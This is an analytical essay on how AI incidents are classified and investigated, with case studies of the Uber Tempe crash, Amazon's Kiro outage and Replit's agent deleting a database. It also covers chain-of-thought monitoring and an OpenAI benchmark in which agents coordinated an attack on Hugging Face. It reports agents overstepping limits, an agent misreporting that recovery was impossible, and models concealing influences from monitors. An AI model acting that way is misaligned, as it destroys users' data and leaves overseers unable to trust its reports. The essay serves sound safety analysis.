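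In one example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man because Facebook had translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The news reports show that the system's goal was translation. To infer the other labels, annotators look up earlier incidents with the same goal and draw on specialists' knowledge of translation systems. Here, the labels included limited training data and distributional bias, a skew in the data the system learned from.

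Annotators mark each label as "known" or only "potential". In the first 41 incidents, 51% of the labels were "potential". That figure includes the goals, which are nearly always known. If annotators were sure of every goal, about 61% of the labels for technologies and causes were only potential:

51.3 ÷ (100 − 16.2) ≈ 0.61

In an early trial, goals made up 16.2 percent of all labels. The trial's figures don't describe the database today, but they show how little a specialist could establish about a system from press coverage.

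Later collections could usefully copy the practice of marking uncertainty. But using old labels to guide new ones can make a database more consistent without necessarily making it more accurate. If annotators attribute the first few translation failures to limited training data, whoever labels the next one starts with that explanation in mind. In the 2023 conference version, Pittaras and McGregor treat disagreement between annotators as a sign that a system is opaque and hard to diagnose. It could equally mean that two definitions overlap, in which case more information about the system would not help.

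A much larger collection doesn't solve the problem if its texts lack the information. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, assembled 9,705 news articles from three incident collections and used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to extract what organisations or authorities did in response. The model found such actions in about 6,900 articles and sorted them into 32 categories, including restrictions on a product, lawsuits, compensation and denial of responsibility. Popchanovska and colleagues call the result a taxonomy of failures, but it classifies responses, not causes.

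Popchanovska and colleagues also leave the question in their title unanswered. An article may report that a company withdrew a feature, but they did not measure whether similar incidents then became rarer. They count articles, so one notorious incident can be counted many times. The taxonomy is most useful to investigators as a list of possible remedies.

Medical devices have a better source of reports, because US law requires manufacturers to tell the Food and Drug Administration about certain problems. In *More than algorithms* (2023), David Lyell and colleagues analysed 266 such reports on devices that use machine learning. They separated device problems, which start with the equipment or its data, from use problems, which start with how someone uses it. Device problems made up 93% of the events, and most concerned the data going into the device rather than the algorithm. The other 7%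 were use problems, which were about four times as likely to involve harm.

The fourfold difference is based on about 19 use problems, and the reporting process may have inflated it. Equipment can record its own faults, but a clinician's misuse of a working device may go unnoticed unless a patient is hurt. If so, harmful use problems would reach the database more often than harmless ones.

The division would also be awkward for the hypothetical deletion. A coder could call it a device problem, because the agent's input included an outdated configuration file, or a use problem, because the engineer approved the deletion. If the coder may choose only one, the other problem goes unrecorded. Lyell and colleagues' finding about data still gives investigators of AI agents a good reason to check what the system received before they look for a defect in the model.

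### Measuring whether coders agree

Counts from any collection are worth little if a second coder would have sorted the incidents differently. The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases in which two coders choose the same category, but it can be high merely because one category is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

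A study of nuclear incidents supplies the numbers for an example. Xiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *G-SHARE*, had a language model diagnose reports of human error at Chinese nuclear plants and compared its answers with an expert's on 30 of them. The model and the expert agreed on 25, or 83.3%. However, the expert chose "violation" 23 times and the model chose it 27 times. If each had handed out labels at random in those proportions, both would have chosen "violation" in 69% of the reports:

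(23 ÷ 30) × (27 ÷ 30) = 0.690

The other categories that both used add 0.004, so chance agreement is 0.694, and

κ = (0.833 − 0.694) ÷ (1 − 0.694) ≈ 0.45

The model achieved a little under half of the possible agreement beyond chance. A program that answered "violation" every time would have matched the expert in 76.7% of the reports, but its kappa would have been 0.

On a common scale, a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 is "moderate" and one above 0.80 is "almost perfect". Wang and colleagues report values from 0.74 to 0.93 for their 12 modes and 0.95 for autonomy. These values are high, but they come from 139 incidents that two researchers coded independently. The same researchers then divided the other 556 between them, so most incidents had only one coder.

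The figures for rare modes are also less certain than they look. At the overall rate, only about eight of the 139 incidents would involve limited visibility. If each coder found eight such incidents, kappa would be 0.87 if they agreed on seven of them but 0.73 if they agreed on six.

The two coders had also written the definitions together over many rounds. A similar caution applies to MAST, a taxonomy of failures in systems where several AI agents work together. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2026) derived MAST's 14 failure modes from records of what the agents did and reported a kappa of 0.88. Neither study's figure shows how well newcomers would agree if they had only the written definitions. The MAST coders had an advantage over people working from news articles because they could read the exchanges in which the failures occurred. However, MAST covers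 coordination among agents and is little help in cases where a person approves an agent's proposal.

Tests of the reliability of HFACS have had mixed results. In *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015) reviewed the published studies and judged the system generally reliable, though Wiegmann and Shappell had created it. In *Evaluation of the HFACS-ADF safety classification system*, Olsen and Shorrock (2010) found poor agreement among people who used an Australian military version. In *Evaluation of a Human Factors Analysis and Classification System Used by Trained Raters*, O'Connor and colleagues (2010) studied trained users of the US military version and also had doubts about the reliability of its detailed codes.

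Part of the conflict is about how finely the coders had to sort. Choosing among four tiers is much easier than choosing among the 101 codes of version 8.0. Two coders could readily agree that the engineer's state of mind was a precondition for the deletion, but disagree on whether to code it as "inattention" or "inaccurate expectation". A study that measured agreement only by tier would count these coders as agreeing, even though the company might respond to the first code by reducing distractions and to the second by improving the screen.

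### Language models as coders

Sorting thousands of reports by hand is slow, so researchers are testing whether language models can do it. In *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2025) gave models 100 accounts of accidents in private and other small-scale flying. For each account, the models had to choose every category that applied from ten in the lower two tiers of HFACS.

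| Model | All categories correct and none extra | At least one correct | Share of assigned categories that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 7% | 88% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12% | 83% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with extra training for the task | 18% | 88% | 52% |

The models look much better in the second column than in the third, because a model that suggests several categories will often include a correct one. Nearly two thirds of the categories that GPT-5-mini assigned were wrong according to the reference labels. Ahmadi and colleagues tested small models from 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to what the best current models can do. They also left out supervision and organisational influences on the grounds that these seldom matter in private flying, but they matter a great deal in a company that runs AI agents.

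Another trial suggests that automated coding may do the most damage when causes are organisational. The model in Xiao and colleagues' study answered nine questions about each report, such as whether a procedure existed and whether it was correct, and its answers determined the diagnosis. The expert had found a management deficiency in three of the 30 reports, but the model found none. In two of the three, it missed a defect in the procedure and diagnosed a violation, which moved the fault from management to the operator.

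The model diagnosed a violation in 262 of the study's 266 reports, up from 144 with an earlier version of its instructions. Xiao and colleagues regard the change as an improvement because violations dominate in practice, but experts had labelled only 30 of the reports. A company that used such a tool on its own incidents could conclude that nearly all of them came from people breaking rules.

"Violation" also has an unusual meaning there. One worked example is diagnosed as a "violation" even though the operator did not act intentionally, had adequate training and had a correct procedure to follow. Under Reason's definition a violation is deliberate, so the same event would be a slip, a lapse or a mistake. Adding these counts to HFACS counts would combine two different things under one name.

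A model may also contradict itself. In *Developing Prompts to Facilitate Generative Pre-Trained Transformer Classifying Decision-Errors in Flight Operations*, Li, Saunders and Amanzadeh (2024) asked ChatGPT to list the crews' decision errors in two airline accidents, and its answers varied widely with a setting that controls randomness. One answer listed the blocked airspeed sensors on Air France flight 447 as a decision error, although they were a technical fault. In *Automating HFACS-Based Mishap Analysis Using AI-Assisted Text Classification*, Plioutsias and Sarkar (2026) built a tool that matches phrases in accident reports to HFACS categories. The tool has trouble with context, so they offer it only for a first pass that an investigator then reviews.

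The most favourable results come from MIT, which uses a language model to classify everything in the AI Incident Database. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which eight models and two experts classified ten incidents under five taxonomies. The experts agreed only modestly with each other. Their weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for close ratings, was 0.31 for severity of harm and 0.56 for risk level under the EU's AI Act. They then discussed their differences and settled on joint labels, which served as the standard for the models.

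Several models agreed with the joint labels on severity at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other. The experts' agreement was low, at 0.31, and the two comparisons aren't equivalent, because the joint labels exclude some of the individual experts' errors. On the EU risk level, four of the eight models did worse than chance. MIT then revised the instructions for that taxonomy, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached the experts' level on all five taxonomies. But MIT had developed the revisions on the same ten incidents, and with so few, one changed answer moves the percentage of matches by ten points. MIT plans a larger study with incidents held back for testing.

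For now, a company could reasonably use a model to find past incidents that resemble its own, because a person will read them. Before the company uses a model's counts to decide whether most of its failures come from operators or from management, people should check a random sample of the reports, including some in the categories that the model rarely chooses.

### Why agreement is not proof of a cause

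Suppose a newspaper reports that the engineer "approved the deletion without checking", and ten coders who read the article all choose "inattention". Their agreement shows that the definition is clear and that the article fits it. But if the screen showed only the agent's sentence, inattention probably made no difference, and all ten coders, having read the same incomplete account, would be wrong about why the company lost its data.

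Coders who read reports the same way can also agree on the wrong codes. *Accuracy is Not Agreement*, a 2025 study of automated coding of crash reports, found that three models built on the same language model, BERT, matched one another in 96 to 98% of cases but matched human experts considerably less often. Judged only by the models' agreement, the coding would have looked nearly flawless.

The experts are not a reliable standard either. Their agreement with one another had a kappa of 0.25, and they matched the labels already in the crash data in only 49 to 67% of cases. The specialised model that best reproduced those labels agreed least with the experts. Either the recorded labels or the experts could be wrong, and having more coders read the same reports would not show which.

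Low agreement between investigators makes counts unreliable, since the totals then depend on who did the coding. The category may still be useful. If two investigators disagree about whether an engineer was inattentive, they may lack evidence that could settle the question, such as a copy of the approval screen.

To test whether a category identifies causes, researchers need evidence that the coders did not have. They could have one group code incidents from news reports and another code the same incidents from activity logs, interviews and what the screen showed. If the first group wrote "inattention" and the second wrote "data not available", the news-based category would be wrong even if everyone in the first group agreed. A company can run a small version of this test by coding each incident when the first report arrives and again when the investigation ends, and recording which codes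 change.

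## Three failures and how they were explained

Someone classifying a failure from news reports alone can't tell how much the reports leave out. Three failures with very different amounts of evidence give some idea. A government agency examined sensor data, video and phone records after a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Amazon and unnamed employees gave conflicting accounts after one of the company's services failed in December 2025. After Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's database in July 2025, most of the public evidence came from posts by the customer and Replit's chief executive, and from the agent's own messages.

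### Tempe: the last six seconds

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a main road, away from any crosswalk. Experimental software that Uber had installed was doing all the driving. A 44-year-old employee sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

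| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, classifies her as "other" | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | |
| 1.5 | Other, partly in the car's path; plans to steer around her | |
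| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; too late to steer around her; holds back braking for one second | |
| 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Impact at 39 mph | |

The radar detected the pedestrian when the car still had ample room to stop, but the software didn't brake in time because it discarded her earlier positions whenever it reclassified her. Together, those positions showed her walking across the road, but after each reclassification the software had only a single position from which to predict her path. It treated an "other" object as stationary, and it generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane. It could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk only for someone it had steadily classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

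Uber had also designed the software to hold back hard braking for one second after it detected an emergency, in case of a false alarm. If a crash was then unavoidable within the braking limits, the car would not brake hard just to soften the impact. This sounds like the worst flaw, but it probably cost less than the discarded positions. Under Uber's limits, deceleration could increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second. If the car had started braking at once, it would have lost roughly

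½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second, or 8 mph

The vehicle was travelling at 43 mph, so it would have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph instead of 39. To avoid her within those limits, the software would have had to recognise earlier that she was crossing.

### What the operator could have seen

A camera inside the car recorded the operator for almost 39 minutes on public roads. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, and she looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that her own phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. But the tablet recorded no such use, and her streaming account was playing a television show throughout the trip. The camera couldn't capture the phone in use, so the finding that she was watching it is an inference, though a strong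 one.

Investigators also asked whether paying attention would have helped. The street was lit and nothing blocked the view. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, about 243 feet from the crash site. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to react.

That estimate may be too optimistic because it is based on an ordinary driver. Someone supervising automation also has to judge whether the car is about to brake by itself. Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, so even an attentive operator might have spent part of those seconds waiting to see what the car would do.

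In Endsley's scheme, the operator's error is 1.3, failure to monitor or observe data. This code is easier to defend here than in the invented deletion, because Uber had told her to watch the road before the crash and investigators checked that the pedestrian was visible. Code 1.1, data not available, also fits, because the software never showed the operator its changing classifications and first warned her 0.2 seconds before impact. On the distributed view, the car's computer had the pedestrian's position for more than five seconds but did not pass it on to the operator, who was supposed to act.

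### The company behind the operator

HFACS takes the investigator from the phone to the company's decisions:

| Tier | What the NTSB found | Group of codes |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe act | The operator broke the rule against using a phone | Known deviations |
| Preconditions | She stopped watching the road for long periods, and the software neither braked nor warned her in time | Mental awareness; technological environment |
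| Supervision | Supervisors rarely reviewed the video from inside the cars | Ineffective supervision |
| Organisational influences | Uber had removed the second operator, switched off Volvo's own emergency braking and appointed no dedicated safety manager | Policies and processes; resources |

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which let it run more cars. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's occasional video checks caught 18 operators using their phones. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever checked the video of the operator in the crash.

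The NTSB calls her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and experiments on complacency make the explanation plausible. But her account had been streaming since 9:16 p.m., a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so her attention did not simply drift during an uneventful drive. She may have become complacent over the earlier trips, or she may have ignored the rule from the start. Video of those trips could help distinguish the two, but the NTSB analyzed her gaze only on the last trip.

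The NTSB attributes Uber's failings to an "inadequate safety culture". It defines safety culture partly as values and attitudes, but its evidence consists mainly of missing or neglected procedures. Uber had no corporate safety plan and applied its drug-testing policy only sporadically. Saying that a poor culture caused the poor oversight comes close to using the same facts as both cause and effect. Critics found the same weakness in "loss of situation awareness". The individual findings are more useful because the company can act on each of them.

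### Findings that the categories would not have prompted

Neither scheme would have led an investigator to the discarded positions. HFACS lets an investigator record that an automated system created a hazard, but it doesn't prompt them to ask how the software predicts movement. Investigators found the fault by examining what each sensor had detected and what the software had predicted from it. The categories for AI agents would have helped a little, since they separate observation from understanding, and only understanding failed here.

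Both schemes start with the operator, so they also leave out the road and the pedestrian. A test of the pedestrian's blood found a level of methamphetamine that strongly indicated impairment. The median next to the crash site had a decorative brick pattern that looked like a path, along with signs telling people not to cross there. An investigator who worked upwards from the operator's phone would have had no reason to look at the paving. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks that are hard to walk on.

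The highest level in HFACS is the organisation, but the NTSB also examined the regulators. Arizona required no safety review before a company tested a car with someone inside it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, asked developers only for voluntary safety reports, which it did not assess. Sixteen companies had submitted a report, while 62 held permits to test in California alone.

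HFACS would have prompted a question about Volvo's emergency braking system, because version 8.0 has a code for equipment changes, but only a test could show whether switching the system off mattered. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and it had an interest in the result. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, then recreated the crash on a closed track with a dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

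### One probable cause and six recommendations

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone distracted her. It also listed five contributing factors: Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators, its lack of measures against complacency, the pedestrian's crossing, and Arizona's weak oversight.

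The NTSB named the operator, the last person who could have prevented the death, as the probable cause, but directed its six recommendations at the organisations that had relied on her. Two went to NHTSA, two to Arizona, one to the association of state motor vehicle administrators and one to Uber. They call for safety plans, outside review of those plans and a complete safety management system at Uber.

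Uber's changes also addressed the contributing factors. It restored the second operator, installed a camera that triggers a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and left Volvo's braking switched on. It also changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it, and removed the one-second delay. According to Uber's simulation, the new software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact, though Uber was testing its own product in a scenario it already knew.

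Even this investigation has gaps. Investigators could check the car's speed against Volvo's recorders, but not the classifications, which came from Uber's data. The NTSB had no blood test from the operator and ruled out impairment based on a police drug-recognition expert's examination at the scene. Nobody knows how the pedestrian reached the median or why she didn't wait.

### Amazon's Kiro and the meaning of "user error"

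Rosner-Uddin (2026) reported in the Financial Times article *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system in mid-December 2025. According to four people familiar with the matter, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, one source said the engineers let the agent work "without intervention".

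Amazon blamed the outage on "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the outage briefly interrupted one service, Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 geographic regions, and that it received no customer inquiries about it. It rejected the Financial Times's claim of a second outage at its cloud business as "entirely false". Last Week in AWS, a commentary site, places the outage in Amazon's mainland China operation and objects that "one of 39 regions" plays it down.

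Amazon and unnamed sources agree that an outage affected a cost-tracking service in December and that an AI tool was involved. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes Amazon calling the tool's involvement a "coincidence". The claims that the outage lasted 13 hours, that there was a second outage and that the agent decided to delete the environment come from the unnamed sources. Amazon's statement neither confirms nor denies the deletion, and it describes the outage's length only as "brief".

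"User error" may also cover the acts of two people. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer was using "a role with broader permissions than expected". A role is a named set of access rights, and someone other than the engineer who ran Kiro may have set this one up. In Reason's terms, an over-broad role is a latent condition. If the engineer didn't know how much access the role gave, the situation-awareness code is 2.2, an incorrect mental model. Most people wouldn't call either of these an error by the tool's user.

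The spokesperson added that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it takes any action. The deletion could have gone ahead in at least two ways. The engineer may have approved it, in which case an investigator needs to know what information the approval request contained. Or someone may have switched the requests off, which would fit the claim that the agent worked without intervention. Amazon has not said which happened, and TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that the company never made public its internal report on the cause, which could settle the question.

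### Where the system ends

Whether this was a user's error or a failure of the AI system depends on what the analyst counts as part of that system:

| What the analyst includes | What went wrong | Label | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro's model and software | Kiro had access that it should not have had | User error | Correct the role and remind engineers to check it |
| Kiro with its permissions and approval settings | An agent that was able to delete a live environment did so | AI system failure | Give agents narrower access and block destructive commands |
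| Amazon's whole process for changing live systems | One engineer's access was enough to cause an outage | Organisational failure | Require a second person's review |

Amazon's label comes from the first row, but one of its remedies, mandatory peer review for access to production systems, comes from the third. Peer review protects against mistakes by both engineers and agents, so the label mattered less for prevention than the argument over it suggests. The label matters more to customers deciding whether to buy Kiro and to employees who doubt Amazon's push to adopt such tools, so both sides had reasons to prefer their own version.

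Amazon mainly argues that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or a manual action. This is true of the permissions, since an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand. But the permissions only made the deletion possible. If the press account is right, the agent chose to delete the environment, and the outage required both the access and that choice.

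Amazon could test how much Kiro's choice to delete contributed. It could give Kiro the same task and role a hundred times in a disposable copy of the environment, and also give the task to a group of engineers. If Kiro chose deletion in 30 runs and almost no engineer did, the agent added a risk that the explanation "misconfigured access controls" leaves out. If the engineers chose deletion about as often, Amazon's comparison with a manual action would be fair. The result would not depend on where the analyst drew the system's boundary.

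Incident collections have taken the other side with no better evidence. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), which carries an "AI generated" notice, attributes the outage to a malfunction of the AI system. But an agent that uses the access it has to complete its task may be working as designed. Wang and colleagues state as fact that Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed a two-person sign-off. This is hard to reconcile with Amazon's statement that it added peer review afterwards, unless the sign-off and the peer review covered different things. Classifying this case as a failure of agent authority means accepting one side's account.

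The dispute recurred in March 2026 over outages in Amazon's retail business. An internal document had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the outages, according to a CNBC report cited by Fortune (2026). Amazon publicly acknowledged that an engineer in one incident had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki", but still described the cause as unrelated to AI.

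This closely resembles the invented deletion, in which an outdated file misled the agent and the agent's sentence misled the engineer. The engineer here saw the tool's advice and may not have known that it came from an old wiki page, though Amazon could reasonably call the wiki the original fault. Amazon updated its internal guidance, which might correct the engineer's habits or the wiki but would not make the tool show the age of its sources. An investigator is more likely to consider that remedy if they count the tool as part of the cause.

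### Replit's agent and its account of itself

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was testing Replit's coding agent in a 12-day experiment when the agent deleted his production database during a freeze on changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data, but most of the other details come from Lemkin's posts and his screenshots of the agent's replies.

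In the screenshots, the agent called its conduct a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and admitted to ignoring an instruction to show all proposed changes before making them, SFist (2025) reported. It wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and, when prompted, rated the damage at 95 out of 100, according to Tom's Hardware. Lemkin wrote that the agent told him a rollback (restoring an earlier version) was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He later posted that "the rollback did work", according to LatestLY.

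These statements deserve different amounts of trust:

| The agent's statement | Other evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| It deleted the database | Masad confirmed that it deleted production data | True |
| It ignored an instruction to show changes first | Lemkin's account | Plausible, but no published log confirms it |
| A rollback was impossible and no version survived | Lemkin recovered the data | False |
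| It panicked | None | Impossible to check from the conversation |

Fortune describes the recovery as manual, which doesn't quite match Lemkin's post about the rollback, but the data was recoverable in both accounts. The Stack also quotes a description of the feature in which a rollback covers database changes.

Some coverage accused the agent of lying. Lemkin allowed that the agent might not have known which recovery options it had. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would start by checking the log for evidence that the agent had read about the rollback feature or tried to use it. If it had done neither, its answer was an unsupported guess that it stated with complete confidence.

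When Lemkin asked why events had unfolded as they did, the agent wrote that it had "panicked". This explanation is even less useful as a finding, and it could lead an investigator to a poor remedy, such as trying to make the agent calmer or adding a sterner instruction when the agent had reportedly ignored the last one.

Masad wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted production data and that this "should never be possible". Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones, and announced a planning mode in which users can discuss changes with the agent without exposing their live code. Separating the databases should protect production data whatever made the agent act, as long as the agent can't get around the separation.

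Masad therefore named a much broader cause than Amazon did. Both cases involved an agent with access to a live system, but Replit treated that access as a fault in its product, whereas Amazon treated it as a user's mistake. One reason may be that Lemkin was a paying customer who had publicly told Replit about the freeze, while Amazon's user was its own employee.

NDTV reported that Masad also promised a refund and a postmortem to establish what had happened. An investigator would want that postmortem to include the command that deleted the data, what the agent had read beforehand, and how the freeze worked. If the freeze was only a written instruction, the agent could disregard it. If Replit's software was supposed to enforce the freeze, that software also failed, and separating the databases may not have fixed that fault.

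The false statement about recovery needs a separate remedy. Someone who believes that every version is gone may stop looking for a backup, or start rebuilding and overwrite what is left. Masad said that Replit already had backups and could restore them with one click, so the missing safeguard was a reliable way for Lemkin to find this out. After a deletion, the platform could list the available backups so that nobody has to ask the agent whether the data still exists.

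## What investigators can learn about an AI system's internal state

When Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked", nobody could check whether the word described anything inside the model. Human-factors categories depend on facts of this kind, such as what someone noticed, understood and intended. Suppose the company in the invented deletion had told its agent never to delete production data. The command and the loss would be the same whether the agent took the database for a test copy, and so thought the limit didn't cover it, or registered that it was production and deleted the records anyway.

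An investigator can look for the difference in the activity log, the agent's chain of thought, its later explanation, reruns with one input changed, and measurements inside the model.

### What the log leaves open

An activity log records what reached the agent, such as the server's real name, but not whether that information affected the proposal. The log is therefore more useful for ruling out explanations than for confirming them. For example, if the real name never reached the agent, investigators can rule out that the agent ignored it.

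Even finding the step where a long task went wrong is difficult. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested automated methods for doing this on Who&When, a benchmark of failure logs from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together. Experts had marked the agent responsible and the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have made the task succeed. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, but the best method for identifying the step was right only 14.2% of the time.

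West and colleagues (2025) did better in *Abduct, Act, Predict*. Their method has a model infer a hidden cause, propose a correction and predict whether the task would then have succeeded. It found the decisive step in 47.5% of the logs from automatically generated systems and 29.3% of those from hand-built ones. Stronger models may have since raised these scores.

A high score would still mean only that a model agrees with the experts, who had to judge what would have happened after a correction. Choosing the earliest error is also a convention, and the evidence may not single out one error as decisive. In the deletion, the data would have survived if the agent had queried the server at the start, or if it had checked the label just before proposing the deletion. Only the failure to query the server would count as decisive, although the failure to check the label may be easier to fix.

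### How far to trust reasoning text

The chain of thought seems to show investigators what an agent took into account. For example, the agent might write "the server is production, but the file says staging, so I'll go by the file". Researchers test such statements by planting an influence in the input and checking whether the chain of thought mentions it.

In an early test, reported in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 cues that favoured a wrong answer, such as a user's remark about which option seemed right. The cues lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points, and the models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers without mentioning the cues. Those models are long out of date, but Chen and colleagues found the same problem in newer ones in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They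 asked questions with and without a hint. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

An investigator learns little from an omission in an agent's reasoning text. For example, the server's real name may have affected the agent's proposal even if the reasoning text never mentions it.

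Reasoning text is more informative when the model needs it to complete the task. A model can follow a hint in one step, but it may have to write out a complicated plan. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) found that models had difficulty hiding what they were doing from a monitor on tasks that required written reasoning. An investigator can therefore rely more on the reasoning text for a twenty-step plan than for a quick choice of label, which the word "staging" probably was.

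Reasoning text is also more useful to investigators for some models than for others. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that monitorability, the extent to which someone can detect a model's behaviour from its reasoning text, had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. A method that worked on one model's reasoning text may not work on its successor's.

### Explanations after the event

An agent's answer to "why did you do that?" is even weaker evidence. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of internal pathways estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method schools teach, adding the ones and carrying the 1. The answer was correct and the explanation was sensible, but the explanation did not describe the process the researchers had traced.

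In *A Practitioner-Accessible Error Taxonomy for the Missing Layer of AI Safety Classification*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Beyer (2026) says that an AI system that has to explain a mistake builds a tidy story backwards from the outcome instead of returning to the point of decision. Beyer calls this problem "Retrospective Coherence Bias" and claims that such explanations are "almost always wrong", but gives no rate. The name is useful, but the taxonomy is based on one user's experience of more than 660 hours of mostly legal research with one model, Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody has measured whether other people would apply its 22 patterns in the same way. Beyer also often identified errors by asking Claude to classify its own mistakes, so some of the categories may come from the kind of explanation that Beyer warns against.

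People reconstruct their reasons too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right, but none gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. The engineer who approved the deletion may likewise be sincere but wrong about why eight seconds seemed enough.

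Human testimony still has an advantage because the engineer can remember things that no log recorded, such as a colleague's warning or a phone call, and an investigator can check them. An agent questioned at the end of a session works from the conversation in its context window, most of which the investigator can also read.

With an agent, unlike a person, investigators can copy the session up to the moment before the deletion and ask the copy which database the command will affect. As with the frozen simulations that researchers use to measure situation awareness, hindsight can't affect the answer, because the copy has no information about the outcome. But the question may prompt the agent to check something it would otherwise have overlooked, so the answer shows what the agent could work out at that point, not necessarily what it had worked out.

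### Reruns and measurements inside the model

In a rerun, the investigator restores the agent's situation and changes one input. Suppose the agent proposes the deletion in 90 of 100 runs with the original file, and in 5 of 100 when the prompt also states that the server is production. The missing information explains most of the behaviour. If the agent still proposes the deletion in 85 runs, the missing information explains very little of it. The investigator learns this without trusting anything the agent wrote.

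The restored situation may differ from the original in important ways. In a post on testing its models through simulated deployments, Anthropic cautions that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. The model may recognise the test without saying so in its text.

Researchers can study a model's internal state through its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They can train a simple program, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether the model is handling, for example, a test database or a live one. Accurate predictions would show that the information was present at some stage of the computation, but the model may not have used it. To find out whether it did, researchers have to alter the relevant activations and see whether the output changes. Even then, the label "live" in the probe's training examples may not correspond exactly to what the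 model computed about the database under investigation.

### The investigation at OpenAI

An inquiry into an intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, shows how much investigators can learn from logs and reasoning text. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit a specified weakness in software. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but roughly 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face.

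*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did and why. Two of the investigators work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and mid-August. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, including what the agents' reasoning was and whether the agents had concealed their actions. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how far the security breach extended.

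The investigators worked with about 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw chains of thought. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

The investigators' understanding changed as they received more transcripts. They began with about 80 that OpenAI had selected, and received about 200 more during the first visit. After the second visit, OpenAI's analysis indicated that this set held only about 30% of the agents' activity. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To check this larger set, the investigators took 100 random messages and found the agent behind all but one.

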